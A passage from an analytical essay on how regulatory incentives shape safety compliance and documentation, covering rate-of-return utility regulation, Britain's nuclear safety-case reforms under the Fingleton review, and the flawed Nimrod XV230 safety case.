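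Pollution control provides a closer test of Averch and Johnson's theory. A 1990 federal law limited sulphur emissions from coal plants but let each plant comply by buying emission permits, burning low-sulphur coal, or installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. A scrubber cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for a whole coal plant. It would also enter the rate base, whereas low-sulphur coal was an operating cost.

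Cicala studied 384 generating units that had burned high-sulphur coal without a scrubber. The units that left regulation became 7 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to have a scrubber, and 10 points more likely to burn low-sulphur coal. Only 3 of about 200 such units installed a scrubber within six years of leaving. Cicala also cites a 2010 study by Meredith Fowlie that used a different method and found signs of the same bias in how plants controlled nitrogen oxides.

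The finding about scrubbers is probably the most useful one in this literature for safety regulation. Every option satisfied the law, and owners who could earn a return on equipment were more likely to choose it. The finding concerns how companies complied and does not show that regulated owners cut pollution further than the law required.

Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) challenged the result on coal prices in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, a comment on Cicala's study. They reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Their estimate was less than half of Cicala's and not statistically different from zero. The extreme cases included the plants of a single company, which had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone began to discuss restructuring.

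In reply, Cicala (2021) agreed that plants with unusually expensive coal strongly influenced the average, but argued that these plants, which had been locked into long contracts, secured market prices only after deregulation. Coal and gas plants both reduced their fuel prices by the amount they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. The two sides disagree about what freed one company from its contracts and how much a few large savings should count, so it would be unwise to treat 12 per cent as the typical cost of regulation. The dispute is about fuel prices, not scrubbers.

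### What a higher allowed return does

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used four decades of reviews covering all the major American electricity and gas companies to test whether a company's capital grew when its allowed return on equity (the shareholders' part of its funding) rose relative to government bond yields. They compared each company with itself over time in the same state, and removed changes that affected all companies at once.

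The latest version of *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) reports that one extra percentage point of return on equity is associated with 2 to 4 per cent more capital. The 2022 draft (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2022) gave a figure of about 5 per cent, but that referred to new investment, not to everything a company owns. Companies raise about half their money from shareholders, so an extra point on equity adds roughly half a point to the return on the whole rate base.

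The main estimate in the 2025 draft, from 1,298 observations, was 3.4 per cent more capital, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Total operating costs did not rise significantly. Most of the clear growth was in local distribution networks. This pattern would be expected if companies wanted more capital because it earned a margin, and would be hard to explain by general extravagance.

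Taken literally, though, the 1962 model predicts that a higher cap on the rate of return leads a company to use less capital. Suppose that, after paying for fuel, a company could collect at most $200 million a year with $2 billion of capital, or $216 million with $2.4 billion. Its capital costs 8 per cent a year. Under a 10 per cent cap, it makes a profit of $40 million with $2 billion and $24 million with $2.4 billion, so it chooses $2 billion. If the regulator lowers the cap to 9 per cent, the company may keep only $180 million with $2 billion, and its profit falls to $20 million. It would still make $24 million with $2.4 billion, so it expands.

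The evidence therefore supports a looser version of the theory. Commissions usually hold prices well below what customers would pay, and a company has to persuade them to approve its projects. It has more reason to seek approval when the allowed return exceeds its cost of capital by a wider margin. Other explanations are possible. A commission that wanted more investment might raise the allowed return to get it, and some of the extra capital may be existing assets that changed hands.

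The distortion also costs less than its fame suggests. The 2025 draft's central estimate is that customers overpaid by $7.2 billion a year, but $6.2 billion of that would have arisen without any extra capital, because companies earned too much on the capital they already had. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call the distortion of investment largely a second-order matter for consumers. They add that other problems, such as slow permits, can lead companies to build too little.

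Cicala (2025), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, asked why customers did not seem to gain when generation became cheaper. The companies that had given up their power plants still owned regulated power lines, and nine years later the average one held $0.45 billion (9.5 per cent) more capital in its lines and related equipment than similar companies nearby. This fits Joskow's view of commissions. If a commission worries mainly about the total bill, a fall in one cost leaves room for a company to add capital elsewhere.

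Rate-of-return regulation can also give companies an incentive to keep old capital in use for too long. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant (*Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets*, 2024) note that companies in regulated states have retired coal plants more slowly than companies elsewhere, and they model the choice between cutting costs and keeping old capacity in use. A company with this incentive may prefer to keep an ageing plant open when closing it would be safer.

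### When the commission refuses to pay

A commission can issue a disallowance, which stops a company from charging customers for a cost the commission considers imprudent. This gives the company a reason to avoid waste, but only if the commission can recognise waste. That is easier for gas, where the commission can compare a plant's bill with the public price, than for coal, where it cannot easily tell whether the plant could have paid less.

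Disallowance can also strengthen the preference for capital. Let θ (theta) be the share of its fuel costs that the company expects to recover. It pays c for a tonne of fuel, but expects customers to repay only θc. The condition for fuel becomes

R<sub>F</sub> = c × (1 − λθ) / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5 and θ is 0.9, the company treats fuel as 10 per cent more expensive than it is. It already treats capital as costing 6 per cent instead of 8, so it now has two reasons to replace fuel with equipment. The threat may still be worthwhile if it makes managers look for cheaper fuel. But if the commission examines fuel costs closely and approves equipment readily, the company will buy more equipment.

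The opposite happens when the risk falls on capital. With s at 10 per cent and r at 8 per cent, a company that expects a one-in-five chance of refusal expects to earn only 8 per cent, which leaves it no margin. In practice a smaller chance would deter it, because shareholders might lose their investment as well as the return on it. A commission that often refuses capital could therefore stop gold-plating but also discourage useful safety equipment.

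A dispute in Maryland shows what can happen when companies face less risk that the regulator will disallow their spending. In 2019 the state's commission agreed to try approving companies' plans for several years at once. Baltimore Gas and Electric then filed a plan that included $30 million for the first substations and other equipment to serve a large redevelopment, although the project's main tenant and its developer had drastically scaled back their plans in 2017. Wired Group (2025) says it recommended cuts, which the commission rejected, and had also warned that multi-year plans would remove the risk of disallowance. This is one side's account, because Wired Group was a consultant to the state's consumer advocate, which represents customers.

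Disallowance affects paperwork because a company defends its spending with documents. Suppose a company has built a $500 million plant, and a thicker file of safety studies would cut the chance of the commission disallowing the whole amount by 1 percentage point. The file is worth $5 million to the company, even if nobody learns anything from it. A commission that tries to prevent gold-plating by threatening to disallow costs may therefore encourage procedural inflation.

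### When a document earns a return

Whether the Averch-Johnson model applies to a safety document depends on how the company recovers the document's cost. The table shows what a company gains from spending $1 million on extra documents that have no effect on safety or on the regulator's decisions.

| How the company recovers the cost | Gain from $1 million of extra documents |
|---|---|
| It sells at a price it cannot raise | Loses $1 million |
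| The commission will not change its prices until the next review | Loses $1 million |
| Customers repay operating costs at once, dollar for dollar | Nothing |
| The documents enter the rate base, with s at 10% and r at 8% | $20,000 in the first year, then less as the asset loses value |
| A client pays cost plus 10% | $100,000 |

In the third row, the company has no reason to either resist or want the documents. Rate-of-return regulation therefore makes paperwork profitable only if the documents count as capital or the company earns a percentage fee on them.

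Documents can count as capital when they form part of building something. Accountants commonly include design, engineering and licensing work in the cost of a new plant, so a fire study that a company needs before opening a power station might enter the rate base along with the turbines. The yearly review of that study would normally be an operating cost. If companies responded to this difference, they would write long analyses before a plant opened and neglect them afterwards. They would also rather buy a document-management system than pay people to think about what goes into it. In the 2025 draft, an extra percentage point of return on equity was associated with about 3 per cent more assets in the category that includes offices, trucks and computer equipment, though this estimate was less certain than the one for distribution networks. None of these studies separates safety documents from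 other spending, so nobody has shown that companies inflate them to earn a return.

Even when a utility can include a document in its rate base, it has more reason to buy useful equipment. A boiler earns a return and also saves fuel, while an empty office tower or a study that nobody uses only earns the return. Useless documents become attractive only when the commission has stopped approving equipment but still accepts studies without much question.

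A percentage fee is simpler because it rewards any spending the client accepts, as it did for the contractor in the earlier example. Its effect therefore depends heavily on which costs are accepted. Cicala gives the example of the American "80/20 rule" for health insurers, which limits their revenue to a set percentage above what they spend on medical care. If care must make up at least 80 per cent of revenue, an insurer that spends an extra $100 on care can collect an extra $125. Administrative paperwork has to come out of the remaining 20 per cent, so insurers have a reason to limit it even as they spend more on care.

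Documents that earn no margin can also be profitable if they help a company win approval for equipment. With s at 10 per cent and r at 8 per cent, a $500 million plant earns $10 million a year more than the cost of its capital. The company will gladly commission a $5 million safety study to get the plant approved, and if customers repay the study, it has little reason to look for a $1 million study that would do the same job. Once approval is certain, it has no reason to add pages. A pattern that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found may be related. The operating costs of distribution networks rose by nearly 5 per cent with each extra percentage point of return on equity, although total operating costs did not rise, and they suggest that the new equipment added these costs. Inspections and paperwork might be among them, but the data don't show whether they are.

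A limit on customers' bills has the opposite effect. Suppose a commission will let bills rise by only $1 million a year in total. The company could use the increase to cover $1 million of safety reviews, which earn shareholders nothing, or the return on $10 million of new equipment, which leaves them $200,000. It would choose the equipment and keep the reviews as short as the safety regulator allowed. Power-line capital grew after generation became cheaper, which suggests that companies do add equipment when bills have room to rise. A company with a rate base may buy too much equipment and produce too little documentation, including documentation that would have made people safer.

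The model's broader lesson applies to safety rules. When a company can comply in several ways, it will favour the one whose cost it can recover at a profit, and the scrubbers are good evidence for that. But the specific prediction that firms will use too much capital does not extend to firms without captive customers. An oil company sells at a world price and an AI developer competes for its users, so neither can add the cost of a safety case to a rate base and bill the public for it. If such a firm writes too much safety documentation, there must be another cause, perhaps managers who want protection from blame or clients who pay by the hour.

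The remedy also depends on how the company profits from documents. If they enter a utility's rate base, the commission can treat them as operating costs instead, so that the utility earns no return on them. If a contractor earns 10 per cent on everything it bills, the client can offer a fixed fee instead. A contractor paid its costs plus a fixed $50,000 makes the same profit whether the job takes 500 hours or 800. It therefore gains nothing by writing a longer document, but the fee doesn't reward better engineering either.

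## How British nuclear safety cases grew

Much of Britain's nuclear industry can pass its costs on. Taxpayers pay to dismantle old reactors and build nuclear submarines, and many contractors charge their costs plus a profit margin. In 2025 the prime minister asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to find ways of delivering nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the problem. One of his main examples was safety cases, which he thought had become so long and complicated that no single person could read and understand them.

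The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. An operator must produce a safety case before it builds, starts up, runs or dismantles a nuclear facility, and must update the case whenever the plant changes significantly. ONR's inspectors judge the case against the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides. In principle, the operator writes the case for its own staff to use. A large project also needs planning consent, environmental permits and other approvals, and the combined paperwork often runs to tens of thousands of pages.

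### Why operators add pages

An operator often does not know how much analysis will satisfy ONR. Fingleton found that regulators would often tell an operator that its case was not good enough, but not what would be, because they saw working that out as the operator's job. Operators therefore do more than they think necessary, hoping to win approval first time. If an inspector still asks for more, they usually comply, because they expect a dispute to cost more than the extra work. Some newcomers to the industry also worry that arguing will damage their reputation with regulators.

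At the Winfrith site in Dorset, a specialist contractor had spent four years removing asbestos from an old reactor under an approved plan. After a change of regulators, the site lost that approval and had to obtain its own asbestos licence, although the contractor already held one. The new licence duplicated records and did not change how anyone did the work. Fingleton estimates that the resulting 12-month delay cost about £4 million in staff and contractors, plus £4.5 million for postponing the next phase.

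That comes to about £700,000 a month. If an inspector asks for a £500,000 study that the operator considers worthless, paying for it is cheaper than spending a month persuading the inspector to drop the request. Fear of delay can therefore lengthen a safety case even when the operator pays for all of it.

Operators sometimes do extra work that nobody has asked for. One operator told the taskforce that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said that the operator had never asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, successfully argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility, saving about £94 million and nine months. This suggests that operators could avoid some of the cost by challenging regulators more often, although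 one success does not show how often challenges would fail.

A shortage of experienced staff makes operators more cautious. An engineer who has worked on several reactors may be confident enough to explain why a piece of guidance does not apply. Fingleton found that operators without that expertise treated the regulator's guidance as a list of requirements.

Several groups may then review the same analysis. Government guidance divides the control of risk into three "lines of defence". The people who run an activity manage its risks, a second group checks that they do so, and internal auditors examine how well both groups work. The regulator should stand outside all three. In the defence programme, however, Fingleton found that the second and third groups were both re-examining technical details that Rolls-Royce, the programme's technical authority, had already covered, and that the defence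 regulator had taken on part of the auditors' role. An independent check may catch a mistake, but when every reviewer looks at the same calculations, the operator has to answer more questions about them and other risks may get less attention.

### Who earns money from a longer case

Operators hire consultants to help write their safety cases, and some regulators hire consultants to help assess them. Fingleton argues that this has sustained a consultancy industry that "thrives on complexity" and has little reason to work efficiently. The incentive is clearest when consultants charge by the hour, because they earn more from a 2,000-page case than from a 200-page one, and an assessor who raises another question creates more work for both sides. Consultants also leave when the contract ends, so the people who run the plant may never learn the reasoning behind its safety case.

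His clearest figures are for a different document, the regulatory justification. Before Britain adopts a new type of reactor, the government must decide that the reactor's benefits outweigh any harm to health from radiation. The decision is often a high-level summary with standard text about the law and the reactor. Yet each application costs the environment department about £750,000, and can cost the developer the same amount. The department has appointed eight consultancies to an £8.7 million framework for this work. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate justification process.

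Consultants may not have caused safety cases to grow. Operators and regulators also hire them because they cannot recruit enough specialist staff. Several regulators pay too little to attract such staff. If the government banned consultants without training replacements, safety cases might become shorter only because nobody could do the analysis.

The regulator can pass on its costs as well. ONR recovers about 95 per cent of what it spends from the firms it regulates, and it bills for its inspectors' time with no upper limit, so it saves little by asking fewer questions. It does not profit from asking more, because it may charge only what it spends and cannot build up reserves.

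Many firms work on cost-plus contracts, so longer safety cases need not reduce their profits. Fingleton found that these contracts gave firms little reason to challenge excessive demands. He also warned that unless the contracts changed, the public would keep paying the costs of regulation and see none of the savings from reform.

### How ALARP becomes a ratchet

The duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) should prevent excess, because it excuses firms from grossly disproportionate precautions. Fingleton argues that nuclear operators and regulators have focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

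ONR's numerical targets are his main evidence. Britain's framework for judging risk has three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and risks in the middle band are allowed if they have been reduced as far as reasonably practicable. Risks in the lowest band are "broadly acceptable", and regulators do not press for further reductions. ONR sets a figure for each boundary between the bands. For someone living near a nuclear site in normal operation, the upper figure is the legal limit of 1 millisievert (mSv, a measure of radiation dose) a year, and the lower, called the Basic Safety Objective, is 0.02 mSv.

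The lower figure comes from two assumptions. The first is that a yearly risk of death of one in a million is broadly acceptable. The second is the linear no-threshold model, under which harm rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The dose that carries the acceptable risk is therefore

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

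In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers called this target overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. A passenger on a single transatlantic flight receives about 0.08 mSv. These comparisons do not settle whether the target is too strict, because most of the 2.6 mSv comes from natural radiation and medical procedures, while the target concerns an extra risk that a company imposes on its neighbours. Under the linear model, that extra dose does the same harm whether the person already receives 2 mSv or 8 mSv.

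A better test is to compare the cost of a reduction with its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each receive 0.1 mSv a year, and a £20 million filter would cut that to 0.02 mSv. Each mSv carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, so the filter would prevent 0.004 deaths a year, or about a quarter of a death over 60 years. At £2 million a life, roughly the value the Treasury uses, the benefit is about £480,000. The filter costs more than 40 times that. Fingleton reports that in practice an operator may refuse a precaution at the upper limit only if it costs more than ten times its benefit, and at the lower limit if it costs more than its benefit. ALARP would not require the filter at either limit.

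An operator that hopes for quick approval might buy it anyway, because it has good reason to treat the 0.02 mSv target as a requirement. ONR's defenders say that inspectors use the figure only to decide when to stop pressing. But ONR also describes its objectives as reflecting modern standards, and tells operators that reaching one does not entitle them to stop if a further reduction is reasonably practicable.

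Good performance can then lead to stricter standards. As operators reduced their doses, the industry's average fell, and in 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets to match, although its estimates of the danger from radiation had hardly changed. "Relevant good practice", the established methods that inspectors use as a benchmark, can tighten in the same way. If one plant adopts an unusually cautious measure, inspectors may expect the next plant to have it too. Each change may look reasonable, but nobody has much reason to propose relaxing the standard.

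This problem arose when ONR assessed the design of Hitachi's boiling water reactor. Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, has a rule against lifting loads more than 30 centimetres. Some inspectors cited this rule as good practice for the Hitachi reactor, although its fuel pool was in a different place. They proposed alternatives, including a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the argument had taken considerable time and money.

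### Filters, extra floors and fish

Caution also leads to extra equipment. Hitachi added fine air filters to parts of the same reactor, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv, the benefit under the linear model is one death avoided for every 200 million people exposed for a year. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no price, though the filters look excessive at almost any price.

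The extra cost is harder to judge at Hinkley Point C, the power station that the French company EDF is building in Somerset. The French design it is based on has two separate control and protection systems. To satisfy British regulators, EDF added a third that does not rely on computers. This third system needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor. Together with stricter rules for cooling the equipment, it also added two floors to the buildings that house it. The changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost, but the third system could prevent a disaster if the same software fault disabled the other two. Fingleton does not estimate how likely that is, so we cannot tell from his figures whether the money was well spent.

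The best-known example is fish protection at Hinkley Point C, which draws cooling water from the Severn estuary. Its planning consent requires EDF to keep fish out of the intakes or return them to the sea. Fingleton puts the total cost at £700 million. Specially designed intakes account for £500 million, a fish return system for £150 million, and an acoustic deterrent for £50 million. He reports that the measures would save 0.083 salmon a year, or one every 12 years, along with 0.028 sea trout, 6 river lamprey, 18 allis shad and up to 528 twaite shad. More recent estimates suggest fewer than 100 twaite shad a year.

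*Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) attributes the fish saved to the acoustic deterrent alone, though people who repeat these numbers often compare them with the whole £700 million. If the paper is right, and the plant runs for 60 years, the deterrent costs about £1,500 per fish on the higher estimate of fish saved and £6,700 on the lower. Using the full £700 million gives about £21,000 and £94,000. The estimates cover only five species, so they leave out any benefit to other fish in the estuary.

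Some conservation groups told the taskforce that protecting nature should come before cost, because nobody can put a price on a species. Others thought the system worked well and that costs were high mainly because developers had not planned enough for protecting wildlife. Many would prefer developers to avoid protected areas. Fingleton replies that the same money could do more elsewhere. Removing a weir from the River Monnow, for example, cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat. He proposes letting nuclear developers pay a large fixed sum into a nature fund instead of assessing each local effect. That would probably help more fish overall, but it would not protect the populations that swim past Hinkley Point.

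EDF built the fish protection systems because the planning consent requires them, not to earn a return on them. It will sell most of the plant's electricity at a price fixed by contract, so extra construction costs reduce its profit. Stronger financial incentives alone would not have removed the systems.

### Sizewell C's regulated asset base

Sizewell C in Suffolk, a near-copy of Hinkley Point C, is financed differently. The company's approved spending goes into a regulated asset base, similar to an American utility's rate base. Electricity customers start paying during construction, covering a return on the asset base and other allowed costs. Ofgem, the energy regulator, sets the figures used to calculate the company's revenue each year. Its *Direction to modify Sizewell C Price Control Financial Model (PCFM)* (2026) records the latest round. Only the company responded to the proposed figures,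 and Ofgem then changed five of them.

The arrangement lowers the cost of borrowing because investors start being paid before the station opens. It could also encourage gold-plating, for the reason Averch and Johnson gave, if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. If it were one percentage point higher, £100 million of unnecessary filters would earn investors £1 million above that cost in the first year.

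If the regulator admits only half of any overspend, investors lose £50 million at once and gain £500,000 a year on the other half, so they would need 100 years to recover the loss. The share of an overrun that investors bear therefore matters far more than a small margin on the return.

Such a rule works only after the regulator has agreed a budget. If the filters are already in the budget, the company earns its return on them without overspending. The company therefore has reason to accept safety demands early and resist them later, so the arrangement is likely to limit late additions better than early ones. Yet an unnecessary requirement is usually cheapest to remove at the start of the design.

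The financing also affects whether anyone will take up the reforms. Fingleton suggests that Sizewell C could save billions of pounds, partly by dropping expensive measures that have little effect. The company has to use time and goodwill to win each change, and its investors have little reason to make that effort if customers receive the whole saving, but more if they keep a share. Sizewell C and Hinkley Point C use much the same design, so comparing their final costs may eventually help show how much the financing matters, though Sizewell C will also benefit from lessons learned at Hinkley.

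### How far to trust the diagnosis

Outsiders cannot check much of the taskforce's evidence, which came from two calls for evidence, workshops, meetings and site visits. Fingleton did not cite the submissions or the evidence behind the case studies, so that contributors could speak openly. Firms with a grievance had the most reason to come forward, and the case studies rarely give the inspector's reasons. Fingleton also does not track the length of safety cases over time, so his claim that they have grown rests mainly on what people in the industry told him.

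The evidence that dose targets have ratcheted down is stronger than the evidence that consultants or duplicated reviews have made safety cases longer, because it is easier to check. Anyone can reproduce the calculation behind the 0.02 mSv target, and ONR's published principles record why the regulator lowered its targets in 2006.

Regulation is only one cause of high costs. Reactors in Finland, France and the United States have run far over budget under other regulators, and Fingleton attributes this to technical complexity, divided responsibility and resistance to change, as well as rigid processes. Britain has not completed a reactor since 1995, and the UK government says it is now paying to retrain the workforce and rebuild the supply chain. Defence projects also suffer when ministers cut or postpone their yearly budgets. Fingleton does not estimate regulation's share of the total cost,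 and without one nobody can say how much cheaper the next station would be with shorter safety cases.

Critics of the present system can cite the industry's safety record, which he calls excellent, as evidence that the system has gone beyond what safety requires, while its defenders can credit the record to caution. More recent reports are less favourable. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), the chief nuclear inspector found that the industry had operated safely but that its performance "remained variable". ONR was giving the Hartlepool power station significantly more attention than usual and had found weaknesses in industrial safety at Sellafield, a large site that stores and treats nuclear waste.

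At Sellafield in September 2026, a compressor supplying air to workers in protective suits failed, and so did the backup. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) also reports that lead blocks fell about six metres and a steel crane rope fell near workers in the same half-year. Many factories face similar hazards. Fingleton wants nuclear sites to manage ordinary hazards under ordinary safety rules, unless those hazards could affect nuclear safety. That might free people to concentrate on cranes and air supplies, but it could also reduce the scrutiny these hazards receive. These incidents are too few to show which effect is more likely.

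Regulators and other bodies objected to particular proposals. Fingleton considered moving control of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR, but heard that the overlap caused few problems and that the change would be disruptive. Some people feared that ONR would be less independent if it reported to a department that promotes nuclear power. Supporters of the linear model of radiation risk accept that its estimates are uncertain at low doses but consider it the best tool available.

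The broadest proposal would replace "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Fingleton notes that judges have disagreed about the older phrase, and that Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law. But the older test can require an employer to take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth, which the employer could refuse under a simple comparison of cost and benefit. The UK government promised to consult trade unions as well as industry, and said that any change must not reduce protection for workers and the public.

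### Shorter safety cases, on a slow timetable

Ministers accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, though they changed several. They kept the linear model and the legal dose limits, and rejected fixed legal deadlines for environmental permits because regulators might refuse sound applications that only needed a little more time. They also promised a law that would let ONR consider growth, climate and national security in its decisions. The law could counter the tendency to add ever more caution, but it could also make it harder for ONR to refuse an important project.

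The UK government wants safety cases to become "concise practical statements of safety requirements" that operators own and understand, instead of documents that consultancies write to satisfy regulators. Operators and regulators are to identify what makes the cases complex, agree on simpler methods, and fully adopt them by summer 2027.

A shorter safety case would be easier to use in a control room, but telling operators to be brief does not remove their reasons for writing too much. An operator that still fears a year's delay may produce a 50-page safety case and 5,000 pages of supporting analysis. One that pays its own costs may cut useful analysis along with the repetition. The reform is more likely to work if ONR tells operators early what it will accept, and if contracts let them keep part of what they save. The government has asked industry leaders to report on how they will tackle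 gold-plating. It has also promised to change ONR's charges to reflect inspectors' expertise and the complexity of the case, and ONR could keep a surplus.

The regulators have begun to act. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) describes ONR's new role as interim lead among six regulators, which is meant to prevent disputes like the one at Winfrith. ONR and the Environment Agency wrote to ministers in September about how they would speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has also published a policy reminding its inspectors that the law does not prescribe "relevant good practice". If inspectors follow the policy, an operator should find it easier to argue that a solution used at another plant does not suit its own plant.

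Progress elsewhere has been slower. The Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The government still aims to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027 and to cut the assessment of a reactor design to two years (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*). The new commission to settle disputes between regulators will take longer.

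| Reform | Promised date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A lead regulator for projects with several regulators | March 2026 | ONR has taken the role |
| A clearer definition of tolerable nuclear risk | June 2026 | More than 90 days late at the end of September |
| Revised Safety Assessment Principles | December 2026 | Consultation closed on 18 September |
| Simpler safety cases in full use | Summer 2027 | Depends on operators and regulators agreeing new methods |
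| A Nuclear Commission to settle disputes | Summer 2028 | Needs new legislation |

The revised Safety Assessment Principles may matter most for safety cases, because inspectors judge every case against them and operators write with them in mind. The revision covers some of the dose targets, earthquakes, software and the strength of structures. ONR opened its consultation on 27 July 2026 and planned to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The government had intended its new definition of tolerable risk to guide the revision, but the definition was still overdue when the consultation closed, so operators had to comment without knowing how much risk the government would accept.

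## Safety cases that missed the danger

Fingleton complained that nuclear safety cases had grown too long for anyone to read and understand. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was worse, because it listed the hazard that probably killed 14 people in 2006 but left it unresolved. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) accepted this safety case as showing that the aircraft was safe.

### The loss of XV230

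The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, had flown with the RAF since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand in southern Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes how it was lost. Soon after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke further back. Within a minute the cabin lost pressure. The pilots sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have reached the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher.

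The fire probably began at the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay beside one of the tanks. Its surface could reach 400 degrees. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, connected a second hot duct to it in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

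The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out how the MOD had come to believe that the aircraft was safe. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct, according to its summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

Some doubt about the cause remains. Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and the RAF's inquiry had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. BAE Systems said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But British air accident investigators and the US Air Force's safety centre confirmed the RAF's main conclusions.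 The design was dangerous whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leaking pipe joint.

### How hazard H73 became "tolerable"

Military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted until 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

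BAE Systems recorded the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. The reports it handed over in 2004 left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these hazards, the reports recommended only further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that the customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation.

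The MOD's project team could have found the gaps by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision. After accepting BAE Systems' work, the team classified the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave considered the basis for these classifications plainly inadequate.

QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports.

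The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at their home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Human Factors 101 reports that nobody considered what the burst meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case could only be a formality.

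Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a design flaw destroys one aircraft every 30 years on average, the chance that it destroys none in a given 30 years is about 37 per cent. Part of the record also predated the permanent refuelling equipment, which was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. The RAF had meanwhile started to use its Nimrods more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

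The project team was also under pressure to save money. After a defence review in 1998, the MOD's logistics organisation set out to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how airworthiness reviewers warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and too little experience. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that promotion had once depended on mastering airworthiness but by 2004 depended on controlling costs.

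A team in this position has little reason to look for a hazard that would be expensive to fix. If the team had concluded that H73 was intolerable, it would have had to modify an old fleet or ground it during two wars. Coglianese and Lazer identified the same incentive in firms that must plan for safety. But Haddon-Cave did not find that the team had deliberately avoided looking for such hazards, and thought the cuts had distracted its leaders from the safety case.

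BAE Systems' behaviour is harder to explain with a simple theory of incentives. The company rushed the work and cut corners, although a contractor that bills by the hour would profit from investigating every open hazard. Most likely, it could not charge for more hours or lacked the staff to work them. Either way, it could deliver an unfinished analysis because its customer did not check it.

### A signature that carried no information

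*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) introduced the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident even though it could not have revealed a fault.

Simple probability shows why this is dangerous. Let h be the chance, before any review, that an aircraft has a fatal flaw. Let a be the chance that the reviewer approves the aircraft if the flaw exists, and b the chance of approval if it does not. After an approval, the chance of a flaw is

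ha / [ha + (1 − h)b]

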